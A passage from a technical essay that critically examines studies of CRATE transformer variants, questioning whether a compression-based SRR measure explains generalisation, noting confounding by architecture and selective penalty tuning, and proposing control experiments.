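CRATE-C and CRATE-N may also be the same family of networks. In Yu and colleagues' pseudocode, the tokens pass through a normalisation with a learned scale and offset before attention, while the skip connection bypasses the normalisation. If training reverses the signs of the scale and offset, attention receives the negated tokens. The attention weights stay the same, because they depend on products of two tokens, but the output changes sign. If Hu and colleagues' networks have this layout, CRATE-C with the signs of its scales and offsets reversed computes exactly what CRATE-N computes.

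The 4.65-point gap would then come from training, not from what the two networks can represent. Training starts with positive scales and would have to push them through zero to make them negative. Counting the negative scales in a trained CRATE-C would show how often this happened.

### Correlation with the generalisation gap

Hu and colleagues also asked whether the SRR measure predicts how well a network generalises. They trained 64 networks on CIFAR-10, covering every combination of two batch sizes, two learning rates, two widths, two dropout rates and the four main variants. They stopped training each network when its cross-entropy reached 0.01. They then compared the SRR measure, averaged over all layers, with the generalisation gap, which is the validation loss minus the training loss. Because the training losses were about equal, the gap is nearly the same as the validation loss.

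Kendall's rank correlation between the SRR measure and the gap was 0.445 for tokens of 384 entries and 0.407 for tokens of 768 entries. This correlation is the share of pairs of networks that the measure ranks in the right order minus the share it ranks in the wrong order, so the network with the lower SRR measure had the smaller gap in about 72% and 70% of pairs, respectively.

No other measure had a higher overall correlation than the SRR measure, though at the smaller width the inverse of the classification margin came close, at 0.415. At the larger width, a measure of how flat the loss is around the trained weights did better than the SRR measure when only the variant or only the dropout rate differed.

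Hu and colleagues treat a coefficient closer to 1 as a sign of a stronger causal relationship, but anything that affects both quantities can produce the same correlation. For example, a higher learning rate might shorten the tokens, which lowers the SRR measure, and also reduce overfitting for reasons unrelated to compression.

The choice of variant is the most serious confounder, because changing the layer's formula also changes many of its other properties. Under the experiment's design, each coefficient is based on 32 networks, eight of each variant. Suppose the SRR measure ranked the four variants correctly but did no better than chance within each variant. Of the 496 possible pairs of networks, 384 combine different variants, so the correlation would still be 384/496, or 0.77. This is well above the observed correlations, so differences between just four architectures would be enough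 to explain them. The four variants have 24 possible orders, so a measure unrelated to generalisation would rank them correctly about 4% of the time.

The correlations for single settings fit this concern. At the smaller width, the coefficient was 0.714 for networks that differed only in their variant and −0.067 for those that differed only in batch size. It was also positive for learning rate (0.467) and dropout (0.333), so the variants don't explain all of the correlation. But at most 16 pairs at each width differ in only one of these two-valued settings, which makes the coefficients very uncertain. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is small and limited to the CRATE family.

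### Lowering the objective on purpose

Adding the SRR measure to the training loss is closer to a causal test, because it changes the measure but not the architecture. With the last layer's measure as a penalty, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by 1.13 points for CRATE-C, 0.51 for CRATE-N, 0.10 for CRATE-T and 0.12 for CRATE. These gains are about as small as those on CIFAR-10, and for the two most accurate networks they are well within sampling error.

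Hu and colleagues tried five penalty strengths and chose the one that worked best, which favours positive results. On CIFAR-10, they also penalised other layers one at a time, trying every second layer in each of the four networks. Accuracy rose in 16 of the 24 cases, fell in seven and stayed the same in one. CRATE-C improved whichever layer they penalised. CRATE-N, supposedly the most faithful to the objective, improved in only three of its six cases and lost 0.69 points with the penalty on layer 6.

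It is also unclear which part of the objective caused the gains. The number of non-zero entries has no useful gradient, so unless the program replaced it with a smooth substitute, the penalty acted only through the coding rates. Many penalties also improve accuracy slightly by reducing overfitting.

A good control would use the idea of gradient ascent and reward a high SRR measure at the same strength. If accuracy rose just as much, the gains would not come from compression. A penalty on token length alone would test whether the coding rates matter beyond the size of the tokens. The results for both controls should include the change in the SRR measure, since a penalty that barely changes the measure can't test the measure's effect.

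### What a design can still tell us

A layer's design limits what it can compute, and training determines what it does within those limits. In CRATE, each head's attention weights depend only on the tokens' coordinates in one subspace, whatever the labels. A standard transformer has no such restriction. Yu and colleagues' CRATE-Base, with 22.8 million parameters, reached 70.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 72.4% for a standard vision transformer with 22.05 million. The restrictions therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, and they make the network easier to study because each head has one matrix to examine instead of separate ones for queries, keys and values.

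A derivation can also lead to a better architecture even if it is wrong when taken literally. The test-time-training layers that Liu and colleagues later simplified came from the idea of memorising keys and values. Li and colleagues started from a structural similarity between softmax attention and a two-layer inner network. They replaced about half the blocks of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and fine-tuned the model for about an hour on four GPUs. The new model scored about as well as the original given the same fine-tuning, and generated large images 1.47 times as fast.

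Li and colleagues also give a good example of reasoning from a formula to trained weights. Adding the same vector to every key does not change the result of softmax attention, because it changes all of a query's scores by the same amount. The formula therefore suggests that the average key could drift away from zero during training. They tested this on 5,000 images by dividing the length of the average key by the average length of the keys. The ratio was about 0.5 in a trained network and 0.07 in an untrained one, and 196 unrelated keys would also give 0.07.

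Test-time training is affected by such a shift, so a network that inherits these keys should have problems, and its training did become unstable. Normalising the keys across the tokens fixed this and gave an accuracy of 71.19%. Omitting only the division by the standard deviation still gave 71.15%, but training failed again if the mean was not subtracted.

Li and colleagues used the formula only to predict what training might do, then measured the trained weights and changed the suspected cause. The same approach would work for CRATE's assumption that its subspaces are perpendicular. Researchers could train two networks, one with bases forced to be orthonormal and perpendicular to each other and one with free bases, and compare their accuracy and the step tests of their attention halves. If the constrained network compressed better at the same accuracy, the assumption would be worth building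 into the architecture.
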